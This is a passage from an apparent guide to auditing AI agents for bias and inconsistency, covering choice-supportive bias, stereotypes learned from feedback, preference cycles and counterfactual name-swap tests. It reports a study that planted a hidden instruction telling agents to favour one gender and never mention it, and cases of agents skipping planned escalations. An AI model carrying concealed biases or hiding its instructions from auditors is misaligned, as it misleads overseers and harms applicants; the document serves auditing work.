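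Some models had a larger gap when they could open fewer emails. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of $248 when it could open two emails and $59 when it could open all ten. Priyanshu and colleagues think the other emails dilute the evidence of wealth. In support, they found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, when limited to two emails, opened the two financial ones first in 97% of trials.

A refused lookup is weak evidence that the attribute had no influence on the agent's decision. For example, the trace might show that the agent asked for the user's income and received "access restricted", then learned the income from an email two steps later. As with hidden names, an auditor still has to compare outcomes by group, using cases in which income, job and neighbourhood are related as they are in real life.

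### Favouring an earlier choice

An agent that remembers its own decision may judge the options differently afterwards. In people, choice-supportive bias is the tendency to remember or rate what they chose as better than it was, and what they rejected as worse. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (AAAI 2025), Zhuang, Cao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models that were popular in 2024.

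In a memory test, 17 models chose between two options in each of five pairs, then said which option each feature had belonged to. The features were still in the conversation, so a model could get all of them right. Most models placed good features more accurately when those features belonged to the option they had chosen. The GPT models also tended to assign bad features to their chosen option, which looks more like a habit of assigning everything to that option than favouritism. Smaller models were more biased than larger ones from the same family, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

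A second test, with 19 models, did not depend on memory. One agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits in random order. Another agent then learned which candidate had been chosen and interpreted the neutral traits of both. GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). Every model interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits negatively on average, and most interpreted the chosen candidate's positively or close to neutrally. The same task was given to 284 people, most of whom had a degree or were studying for one. Their scores averaged 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one, a wider gap than for many of the models.

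The researchers then changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in the evaluating agent's prompt. The winner's average rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and the loser's fell from −1.6 to −2.3. The researchers suggest that the bias grows when a model appears to have made the decision itself. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is weak. They report a standard error of 2.09 for the 2.30 average, which is larger than the 1.20 rise. They tested winners against losers under each wording, but did not test one wording against the other.

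The models made the choices, so they may also have picked the candidates whose neutral traits they already viewed favourably. A tester could check this by telling the evaluating agent that the other candidate had won. If the interpretations swap as well, the label is causing them.

Suppose a loan agent handles appeals against its own rejections, and one applicant has changed jobs twice in three years. If the agent's trace describes this as "career progression" before the decision and "unstable employment" afterwards, the agent has reinterpreted a fact to fit the outcome. If its memory keeps only the summary written after the decision, the change would be hidden, and the next review would treat the harsher wording as evidence. A checker can avoid this by giving the original file to a fresh copy of the agent that has no record of the rejection.

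### Stereotypes learned from feedback

Feedback can create a bias about groups that appear nowhere in a model's training data. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. Each model acts as a hiring consultant in an imaginary city with four groups of residents, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model sees one vacancy and one applicant from each group, identified only by group name. It picks one, receives feedback on whether the hire worked out, and earns a point if it did. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model is not told this.

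The jobs fall into four classes, with doctors in one and janitors in another. To measure how far a model sorts groups into classes, the researchers used a stratification index:

SI = 2 − average H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that fall in job class j, and the average covers all groups and runs. The entropy H is 2 if a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they are all in one class. The index therefore runs from 0, for no sorting, to 2, for complete sorting. Random hiring gives 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs per run, which rarely divide evenly among the classes. Human players scored 0.84. The most advanced models in the study averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Within each model family, newer and larger versions sorted more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored over eight times as high as Claude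 3 Haiku when both answered without writing out their reasoning.

A likely explanation for the sorting is that a model that hires a Tufa as its first doctor will probably see the hire succeed, and then has little reason to try another group for the next doctor's job. Sorting does not lower the model's expected score, which is 36 points out of 40 whomever it hires, but a Weki who wants to be a doctor may never get the chance. It is less clear whether the models formed stereotypes as people do. People who played the original game later rated some groups as more competent or caring than others, but the results for the models cover only who got which job.

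Wu, Liu and colleagues checked whether the models had favoured certain pairings of group and job from the start. They had five models fill 400 single vacancies with no history, once with written reasoning and once without. The index ranged from 0.026 to 0.234, which they judged to be safely below the 0.25 for random hiring. That comparison is too lenient, because the 0.25 comes from runs of 40 hires, and chance patterns shrink as the number of hires grows. With 400 random hires divided equally among the groups, the index would be about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.234 without written reasoning, so it may have begun with some associations between names and jobs. It also repeated its pairings across runs more than any other model. The other models' pairings varied far more from run to run, which suggests that early successes produced them.

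Written reasoning and more randomness in the answers did little to reduce the sorting, and telling the models to be fair helped only sometimes. A bonus for variety worked best. It shrank each time a model hired from the same group for the same class of job. With the bonus, nearly all the models sorted less than random hiring would, though Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased. However, when the researchers made some groups succeed more often in certain jobs, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires.

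Relevant information about each person also helped. In a version about resettling refugees, adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. A loan agent knows much more about an applicant than a group name, so it would probably sort people less than these models did. But it also gets feedback only on the people it selects. If it stops approving a group after a few early defaults, it won't see later repayments that could show those defaults were due to chance.

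An auditor who reads one round of such a run will find nothing wrong, because "a Tufa did well in this job before" is true and sounds sensible. The auditor can see the sorting only by tabulating all the decisions by group, along with the feedback that came before each one. If the agent condenses its history into a note such as "Tufas make good doctors", the auditor can no longer tell from the trace that the note rests on a single hire. A name swap on a fresh copy of the agent will also miss the bias unless the tester first loads the original agent's memory, because the copy has none of that history.

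### Bias passed between agents

Some companies divide a decision among several agents, so that one summarises the evidence, another makes a prediction and a third settles disagreements. A bias in one agent may spread to the others, or the others may cancel it out. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a bias and measured how much of it reached the final decision. Their agents used school records to predict whether students would fail mathematics or Portuguese. The researchers gave selected agents a hidden instruction to favour one gender in borderline cases, stay accurate and never mention the instruction.

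Their measure, Favor Bias Strength, compares each group's predicted failure rate with and without the planted bias:

FBS = (b_f − r_f) + (r_o − b_o)

In this formula, b is the predicted failure rate without the bias, r is the rate with it, f is the favoured group and o is the other group. If the bias lowers predicted failures among girls from 30% to 20% and raises them among boys from 30% to 35%, FBS is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. FBS measures changes from the unbiased run, so it excludes any difference between the groups that already existed in that run.

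The simplest system had one agent, which made predictions. A second system added an agent that summarised patterns in the data for the predictor to read, so a biased summary could influence a predictor whose own instructions were unbiased. When only the summarising agent was told to favour girls in mathematics, FBS was 0.228 for Gemini 3 and 0.145 for Qwen3.6 Plus, but indistinguishable from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2.

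The third system added a conventional statistical model and a judge agent. If the predictor and the statistical model agreed on whether a student would fail, the system used the statistical model's figure, and if they disagreed, the judge decided. When only the predictor was biased towards girls, FBS was on average 74% lower than in the second system. For Gemini 3, much of this reduction disappeared when the judge and the summarising agent were also biased.

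Wu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that interacting agents can amplify bias beyond the sum of their individual biases. Their own figures for mathematics, with girls favoured, support this for only some of the models:

| Model | Third system: each agent biased separately, total | Third system: all agents biased together | One biased predictor working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.088 |
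| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 | 0.171 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.290 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 | 0.296 |

The combined effect was clearly larger than the sum only for Gemini 3. For GPT-5.4 the difference was within the margin of error, and for the other three models the combined effect was smaller than the sum. For every model except GPT-5.4, the full system with all its agents biased had a lower FBS than a single biased predictor working alone. The second system amplified the bias for Gemini 3, whose FBS rose from 0.387 with a lone predictor to 0.497 when both agents were biased. Multi-agent systems therefore do not always amplify bias.

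GPT-5.4 was the most resistant model. Its FBS was near zero in most conditions, although it reached 0.165 in the second system when only the predictor was told to favour girls. The bias had more effect when it favoured the group that passed more often, which was girls in mathematics and boys in Portuguese. The test sets were small, with about 79 students for mathematics. Because the researchers planted the bias, the study shows how a bias spreads between agents but not how often one arises by itself.

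In a system like this, the final agent's reasoning is unlikely to reveal the source of a bias, because the judge may cite the summary without any sign that it was slanted. The messages between agents and each agent's full instructions reveal more, so the trace has to include both. The messages may still look neutral, since these agents were told to keep the preference out of their output. A checker can test the suspect summary by replacing it with one from a clean run and rerunning only the later agents. If the predictions change by more than they do between repeated clean runs, the summary was carrying the bias.

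## Inconsistencies among an agent's own decisions and statements

An auditor can test an agent for inconsistency without knowing the correct answer or which factors are forbidden, because the test only compares the agent's own decisions and statements with one another. However, passing the test does not show that the agent has good judgement, since an agent that rejects every applicant is also consistent.

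### Different decisions on the same input

A checker runs each file through the loan agent several times and compares the decisions to see whether the agent both approves and rejects the same file. The checker keeps everything else the same between runs, including what the tools return.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared repeated runs on 50 invented transaction alerts. The agents could look up sanctions, customer profiles and risk scores, and had to escalate, dismiss or investigate each alert. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 82% of the alerts, Claude Opus 4 on 72% and Gemini Flash on 68%. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, reached the same decision on every alert in all eight of its runs. Settings may explain part of the difference, because Qwen ran at temperature 0, which turns off most of the randomness in a model's choice of words,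 while the Claude models ran at their provider's default. But Gemini Flash also ran at temperature 0, and it was the least consistent of the four.

The number of runs affects these scores. If an agent gives one decision with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time. An auditor who compares two agents should run both the same number of times, or report the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which on average does not depend on the number of runs.

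*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) treats disagreement between runs as a signal of the agent's uncertainty. A lender could therefore send a file to a human underwriter when the agent's runs on it disagree.

### Choices that form a cycle

A ranking has to be transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. Suppose the loan agent has a borderline file and a tester offers it two possible actions at a time.

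| Options offered | Agent's choice | Arrow in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, request documents | Request documents | Request documents → approve |
| Request documents, refer to underwriter | Refer | Refer → request documents |
| Approve, refer to underwriter | Approve | Approve → refer |

A program can find the contradiction without any information about what the actions mean. It represents each option as a point in a graph and, for each decision, draws an arrow from the chosen option to the rejected one. It then follows the arrows from each point and reports a cycle if they lead back to that point. Here it would report approve → refer → request documents → approve.

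A cycle matters because the order of comparisons then decides the outcome. If this agent first compares approving with requesting documents, and then compares the winner with referring, it refers the file. If it compares approving with referring first, it ends up requesting documents. An explanation that the final action was "the best of the three" would be false in either case.

The tester should offer every pair in both orders, because an agent that always picks the first option will seem to have a cycle if the tester lists A before B, B before C and C before A. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 models chose between pairs of questions or work tasks and had to start on the one they chose. On the questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. On the work tasks, no clear relation remained after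 the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias. The paper argues that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair, but a user learns more from a report that the agent favours the first option than from one that it has no stable ranking.

Cycle rates also depend on which triples the tester counts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested models as judges of long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It classes a triple as untestable if B has beaten both A and C, because the last comparison can't complete a cycle. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise scores only triples whose first two comparisons form a chain. An agent that chooses at random produces cycles in 25% of all triples but in 50% of the testable ones, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the report states which triples it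 covers.

An agent that passes these tests may still lack a stable ranking. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gave models sets of outcomes that differed only in degree, with seven levels per set. Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning on, ordered pairs of levels correctly 98.2% of the time. But when it compared the same levels with other statements, its preferences rose strictly with the level in only 80.1% of test blocks.

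### How many cycles noise can produce

One cycle does not prove that an agent has no ranking. Suppose an agent ranks A above B above C, but follows this ranking in each comparison with probability 0.7, independently of the other comparisons. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and the opposite cycle with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. It therefore produces a cycle in 21% of three-way tests, only slightly less often than an agent that chooses by coin toss, which does so in 25%.

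If the agent follows its ranking with probability p in every comparison, the cycle rate is p(1−p), which is half the rate at which two runs of the same comparison disagree. An auditor can therefore estimate how many cycles noise alone should produce. If repeated comparisons disagree 42% of the time, noise should produce cycles in about 21% of triples, and a much higher rate needs another explanation.

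Random utility models deal with noise in a more general way. They assume that the agent gives each option a value that can vary from one occasion to the next, and chooses the option with the highest value. Every choice then follows some ranking, but the ranking can change between choices. Let P_AB be the probability that the agent chooses A over B. In every ranking that puts A above B and B above C, A is also above C, so the probabilities must satisfy

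P_AB + P_BC − P_AC ≤ 1

and the same must hold for any three options in any order. The agent in the example passes, because 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.7. An agent that used the ranking A-B-C on 70% of occasions and C-B-A on the other 30% would have the same probabilities. Now take an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Its P_AC is 0.3, so the sum is 1.1 and it fails. No mixture of rankings could produce its choices. In single rounds it would produce a cycle 37% of the time.

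Telling these two agents apart takes many runs. With 20 runs of each pair, the estimate of 1.1 has a standard error of about 0.18. Putting the estimate two standard errors above the limit requires roughly 250 runs of each pair.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided repeated runs by reading the probabilities that models gave to each possible first word of their answer. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning switched off. Each model had to pick the morally worse of two short scenarios, which violated different principles from a list of seven. They tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

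In 36 of the 60 sets, the option that the model favoured in each pair fitted a single ranking. Random choices would do so about 0.24% of the time, so the models were far from random. Only 13 sets fitted a random utility model, but some of the failures may be trivial, because an agent that nearly always follows the ranking A-B-C can still fail this test. For example, if P_AB and P_BC are both 0.99 and P_AC is 0.97, then P_AB + P_BC − P_AC is 1.01, just above the limit of 1.

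The effect of presentation order is harder to dismiss, because reversing the two scenarios changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a random utility model. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. An auditor should test the choices on each case separately before pooling them, because averaging can create a ranking that the agent never used.

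For *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks. Most models were more inconsistent than one ranking with independent noise would allow, even with the wording and order held fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted unseen choices better than a single one. A similar pattern appeared on questions of fact, so the mixture need not reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seemed to switch between rankings of American cities by population, with Denver third in two of them and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They could not rule out noise that is correlated across comparisons, so their results do not establish that the models use several rankings to choose.

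### A choice reversed by a third option

An agent that follows a single ranking should not reverse its choice between two options because a third becomes available, a requirement called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). PrefGraph, a software project that searches choices for contradictions, describes a violation in its report *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*. GPT-4o-mini was given a job candidate with five years of Python experience but no computer science degree. When it could either hold the application or arrange a phone screen, it chose the phone screen. When it could also reject the candidate, it chose to hold the application.

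The same kind of graph can reveal this reversal. For a menu of three options, the program draws an arrow from the chosen option to each of the other two. In the hiring example, the first menu produces phone screen → hold, and the second produces hold → phone screen and hold → reject. The arrows between "phone screen" and "hold" point in both directions, forming a cycle.

Economists say a chosen option is "revealed preferred" to every available alternative. The strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP) forbids any chain of these preferences that leads back to its start. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Paul Samuelson introduced a weak version in 1938, and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains in 1950. The weak version detects only direct contradictions between two options, as in the hiring example. If an agent makes one choice from each menu and its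 choices satisfy SARP, a single strict ranking can explain them all.

PrefGraph tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in five business scenarios. Each scenario had five possible actions, ten cases and five versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. For each combination of case and prompt, the model chose from 15 menus: all ten pairs of actions and five sets of three. This took 3,750 calls at temperature 0. PrefGraph then repeated every menu 20 times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 78,750 calls. The last column of the table averages the published results over the five prompts.

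| Scenario | Passed SARP, temperature 0 | Reversals by a third option | Fitted a random utility model, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alerts | 92% | 2 | 74% |
| Customer support | 88% | 3 | 54% |
| Procurement | 84% | 8 | Incomplete data |
| Content moderation | 82% | 9 | 60% |
| Job applications | 74% | 15 | 62% |

An agent that chose at random would pass SARP about once in 2,000 attempts, so even a 74% pass rate shows a good deal of consistency. The test is also strict, since one inconsistent choice among the 15 can cause an agent to fail.

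The project concludes that the inconsistency is "structural, not noise", because only 8% to 12% of menus gave mixed answers over 20 repetitions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since 8% to 12% is one or two menus in every set of 15, and close calls could account for many of the failures. The random utility results have a similar weakness. If the model always picks A over B and B over C, and picks A over C in 19 of 20 runs, the sum is 1.05. Unless the test allows for sampling error, the model fails because of a single answer.

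These figures come from a project's test of its own software on one old model, which also wrote the cases, so a lender can't use them to estimate how often a current agent would contradict itself. The method is still useful, and the analysis took about three milliseconds per combination of case and prompt, so running the agent takes almost all the time.

PrefGraph attributes the hiring reversals to the compromise effect, which *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines as the tendency of a middle option to become the most common choice once more extreme options surround it. "Hold" became the middle option when "reject" appeared. As with anchoring, the term describes the pattern but does not explain what causes it.

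A stricter form of IIA applies to probabilities. It requires the ratio of P(A) to P(B) to stay the same whatever other options are available, which can be unreasonable. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus. Strict IIA implies a one-third chance for each option, although the blue bus gives the traveller no reason to drive less. A more sensible answer is one half for the car and one quarter for each bus.

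In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They tested the strict form of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which adding an option leaves the odds between the existing options unchanged. When they added a paraphrase of the main wrong answer, the average probability of the right answer fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. Strict IIA would have cut it to about 0.49, so violating the axiom was the better behaviour. But adding an unrelated news topic also shifted the odds between the right answer and its main rival, typically by a factor of about 1.2, even though the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. This shift exceeded the variation between identical calls and is much harder to defend than the first violation.

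### Probabilities that do not add up

An agent might give an applicant an 80% chance of repaying in full and, in answer to a separate question, a 35% chance of failing to do so. These probabilities are inconsistent because they add up to 115%. A checker can detect such errors automatically by testing several rules of probability. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and so must the probabilities of any complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. The probability that an applicant both loses their job and defaults can't exceed the probability that they default.

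The checker should ask for each probability in a separate call, because an agent that sees all the outcomes together can make the numbers add up. It should also average repeated answers and ignore gaps no larger than the usual variation between runs.

An agent's probabilities can add up correctly and still be unreliable. The shifts in odds that Rajput and colleagues measured grew with the length of the list of options, typically reaching a factor of about 2.7 with 255 options. One added option changed the odds by a factor of 1.2, which would move an 80% probability to about 77% or 83%. If a lender approves loans at 80%, adding an irrelevant category to the list could change who gets one. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost removed the problem, but the model then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. A lender who keeps the longer list should at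 least use the same one for every applicant.

### A rule stated and then broken

Suppose the loan agent states that it rejects anyone whose debt payments exceed 43% of income. A program can check the logged decisions against this rule and list every approved applicant above 43%. The tester should ask the agent to list any exceptions before looking at the decisions, because otherwise the agent could add an exception to cover each violation.

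Some statements, such as "I trust the underwriter more than the risk score", are too vague for this, but a tester can still check which one the agent follows when the two disagree. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* by adapting two experiments designed for people. In mid-2024, they tested eight models from the GPT, Llama and Claude families, a smaller and a larger one from each of four model lines.

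In the first experiment, the models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane, diagnosing a disease and recommending music. Each model rated every task 100 times, with no information about how well the expert or the algorithm performed. All eight models gave the human a higher average rating. The gap ranged from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B.

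In each trial of the other experiment, a model saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, for one of six tasks such as predicting heart disease or student performance. It then bet $100 on which would get the next case right. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half of the trials. A model that always bet on the better predictor would choose the algorithm half the time, but on student performance the models chose it 69.9% of the time.

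The published regression implies the following chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task:

| Models tested in 2024 | Algorithm was better | Human was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model of each pair | 78% | 31% |
| Larger model of each pair | 97% | 68% |

When Bo and colleagues described both predictors as algorithms, the models as a group showed no consistent preference, so the label "human" or "algorithm" probably caused the difference.

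To compare the two experiments, the researchers divided how often a model rated the human higher by how often it bet on the human. The median ratio was 2.62, and six of the eight models favoured the human in their ratings and the algorithm in their bets. But a ratio above 1 does not prove a contradiction. A model that always rated the human higher and always bet on the better predictor would score 2, because the human was better only half the time. This would be sensible, since ten past predictions are better evidence than a general opinion of cardiologists. The trials in which the human had the better record are stronger evidence of inconsistency, because the smaller models mostly bet on the algorithm even though both the record and their stated trust favoured the human.

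Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average gap in trust was close to zero, but the models now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. Their bets were far more accurate, and the remaining bias towards algorithms was of borderline significance (p = 0.06). The ratio fell below 1 for all six models, so the ratings now favoured algorithms more than the bets did. An explanation system that relied on the 2024 result would get the direction of the mismatch wrong.

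A lender can run a similar test with invented loan files in which the underwriter and the risk score disagree. In half of the files, the lender swaps the labels, so that the underwriter's recommendation appears as the score's and vice versa. If the agent says it trusts the underwriter but follows whichever recommendation is labeled as the score's, its statement does not match its decisions.

### Reasoning and plans that do not match the outcome

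An agent can reason toward one answer and then give another. For example, the loan agent might calculate that debt payments take up 31% of an applicant's income, note that the limit is 40%, find no other concerns and still return "reject". This contradiction is visible in the trace, unlike a factor that affects the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

A checker can remove the final decision from an agent's reasoning trace, give the rest to a second model and ask which decision the reasoning supports. If the answer differs from the agent's decision, the checker flags the trace. The second model will also make mistakes. If 1% of traces contain a real mismatch, and the second model catches them all but also raises a false alarm on 3% of sound traces, about three-quarters of the warnings will be false. A person should therefore review the warnings before anyone reports them.

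The software around an agent can also create a mismatch. In Khatchadourian's experiments, a program extracted the decision from the agent's answer and recorded a default if it found no valid decision. For transaction alerts, the default was "investigate". The log could therefore contain a decision the agent never made, so a checker should read the agent's original answer before attributing the mismatch to its reasoning.

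Reviewers should compare an agent's plans with its actions. If the loan agent writes that it will check the stated salary against bank deposits, but its trace contains no call for bank transactions, it has not followed its plan. A program can turn each planned step into an expected tool call and search the trace for it. The program should check the call's inputs as well as the tool's name, because the agent could request the wrong person's bank transactions.

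An agent's final decision may not show that it failed to carry out its plan. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, Claude Sonnet 4 handled the same trade record, which had a negative price, in three runs and chose "quarantine" each time. It called a tool to escalate the problem to a person in only one run. If it had planned to quarantine the record and alert someone, it would have left the plan incomplete in the other two.

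A checker that requires the exact same order of steps will raise many needless alarms. For every transaction alert, Claude Sonnet 4 used the same set of tools in all three runs, but it called them in the same order on only 44% of alerts. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analysed 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. Agents were right 90.2% of the time when the structure of their tool calls was stable and 61.2% when it was not. Differences in the inputs to the tools showed no clear relation to success. Harder tasks may cause both unstable tool use and wrong answers, so the finding does not show that forcing a fixed order would help.

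An agent may also have a good reason to change its plan. If the first tool call shows that the applicant has withdrawn, the agent no longer needs to check the salary. The checker should look for new information between the plan and the departure from it, and report the departure as unexplained if it finds none.

### When an inconsistency is not a fault

Some inconsistencies are harmless because the agent is choosing between equally good options. For example, an agent that must pick one of two equally qualified applicants can reasonably pick at random. Varying choices like these violate SARP, which assumes a strict ranking. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, as *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes it, allows ties, so a cycle is a violation only if at least one preference in it is strict. A tester can also allow for ties by letting the agent answer "equal", or by treating pairs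 that split close to 50–50 over many runs as ties. If the agent chooses A over B in 95% of runs, a tie can't explain the other 5%.

Context can also give a model a real reason to change its decision. When GPT-4o-mini could only hold an application or arrange a phone screen, "hold" was the more negative option. Once it could also reject the candidate, "hold" became milder by comparison, and the model may have interpreted it differently. A tester could check this by defining "hold" as "decide within 30 days" in both sets of options. If the decision still reverses, a change in the meaning of "hold" is unlikely to be the reason.

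A refusal can also look like a contradiction. PrefGraph found that in some severe content moderation cases, the model would not choose any of the mild actions on the menu. This counted as a SARP violation, though PrefGraph favors interpreting it as a fixed safety limit. Software that forces every answer into a ranking can't distinguish refusals from contradictions, so it should record refusals separately.

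An auditor can judge whether an inconsistency is a fault by asking what changed between the two decisions and whether that change could be a reason to decide differently. Wasson and colleagues apply this test to their own results. They accept that a model might reasonably rank moral principles differently when the violations are more severe, but not when the same two scenarios appear in the opposite order. When an agent reaches different decisions in two runs on an identical loan file, no change of context can justify the difference. A tie would also be a poor justification, because the applicant is not competing with an equally good one for a single loan.

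## Testing whether one factor changes the decision

A lender that suspects its loan agent of favouring one gender can give it the same applications under women's names and under men's names, then compare the decisions. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose one factor and one decision that it might affect.
2. Decide which words will carry the factor, and write an edit that changes them.
3. Apply the edit to a sample of realistic cases to make counterfactual pairs.
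4. Check that nothing else in each pair changed.
5. Run the agent on both versions under the same conditions.
6. Count the flips in each direction.
7. Test whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain.
8. Estimate the size of the effect, with a margin of error.

The edit is harder to get right than the short arithmetic in the last three steps, because changing a person's gender in a text almost always changes something else.

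### Choosing the words that carry the factor

A tester can convey gender to a language model only through words, such as a first name, pronouns or a field on the form. Every edit therefore changes the wording along with the factor, so Yang and colleagues call it a compound treatment. Each way of conveying gender has its own side effects.

Names are realistic to vary because every application has one, but a name signals several things at once. Replacing "Dorothy" with "Jayden" changes the gender and suggests someone decades younger. Replacing "Fatima" with "Connor" changes the apparent religion, and some names suggest richer parents than others. In one edit, Arcuschin and colleagues changed "Neil" to "Neila", which replaced a common name with a rare one. Testers can limit these problems by matching names on ethnicity, birth decade and social class, and by using dozens of names so that no single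 one determines the result.

An explicit label is clearer, but it can make the text sound unnatural. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) filled templates such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who..." with different groups and asked models to classify the sentiment. Many of the models, which included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, misread positive or neutral sentences about White people as negative more often than average. The researchers doubt that this reflects real hostility. English texts usually mention race only when the person isn't White, so "a White cartoonist" is an unusual phrase, and the models may have reacted to that. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but it is a good reason to distrust labels that real files rarely contain.

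The same doubt applies to a more recent result from Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 percentage points more often when the application specified a minority ethnicity. In one pair, a janitor with an income of $156,564 described himself as either "Caucasian" or "African American". The model flagged possible fraud in the first version and described the income favourably in the second. Few applicants call themselves Caucasian in a loan request, so the unusual word may explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same model also favoured Black-sounding names when screening CVs that didn't state ethnicity.

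The choice of cue used to signal a factor can reverse a finding. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked GPT-5.2 and two small open models for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two of these cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. An auditor who relied on a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one most cues supported about a third of the time.

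One reason is that models often don't recognise the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer users' race, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of users explicitly labelled Black, but for only 9% to 36% of those with a typically Black name, depending on the list of names. So if a test using names finds no effect, the reason may only be that the model didn't associate the names with the intended race. A cue can also change a model's decisions without the model recognising it. OLMo 2 7B never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers.

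No carrier always has the strongest effect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that calling someone a dialect speaker increased bias more than writing in the dialect did. The lender should start with the carriers that appear in its own files, test at least two, and report each result separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend.

### Writing the edit and checking it

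An edit can swap one value for another or add something that the other version lacks. Swapping is usually safer because it keeps both versions equally long and informative. Arcuschin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a model from 2025, accepted 4.0 percentage points more job applicants when their CVs mentioned Spanish. In their example, the edit added both fluency in Spanish and some translation work, so the second CV showed more experience. A follow-up control suggested that the effect was not due only to knowing an extra language, but swapping one language for another would have been a cleaner initial test.

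A swap can't show which of the two versions gets unusual treatment. If the agent approves 56% of files under women's names and 52% under men's, it may be favouring women or penalising men. A third version with only initials would help tell these apart, although a missing name may itself look strange.

A program can list every word that differs between the two versions, and a person or a second model can judge whether those differences change anything besides the factor being tested. This check matters most when a language model writes the edits. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, an automatic judge rejected 42% of the proposed factors because their edits also changed something else. Some strange cases still passed, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

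Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, had an easier task because their cases followed a fixed template. They took patient records from the emergency department of a Boston hospital, added invented first names, and asked five models to rate each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They changed only the gender word and the name, choosing the new name from the same racial group. They left out 22 records where swapping the gender made no medical sense, such as those mentioning pregnancy or the prostate. A lender would likewise have to leave out files that mention maternity leave.

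When an agent has tools, the tester has to make the same edit in every record the agent can open, not just the application. If the application says "Emma" but the credit tool returns a file for "James", the agent may reject the application because the names don't match.

### Running both versions

The two versions need the same model, instructions, tool results and memory. Each needs a separate conversation so that the first decision can't influence the second. The tester must also decide how many times to run each version.

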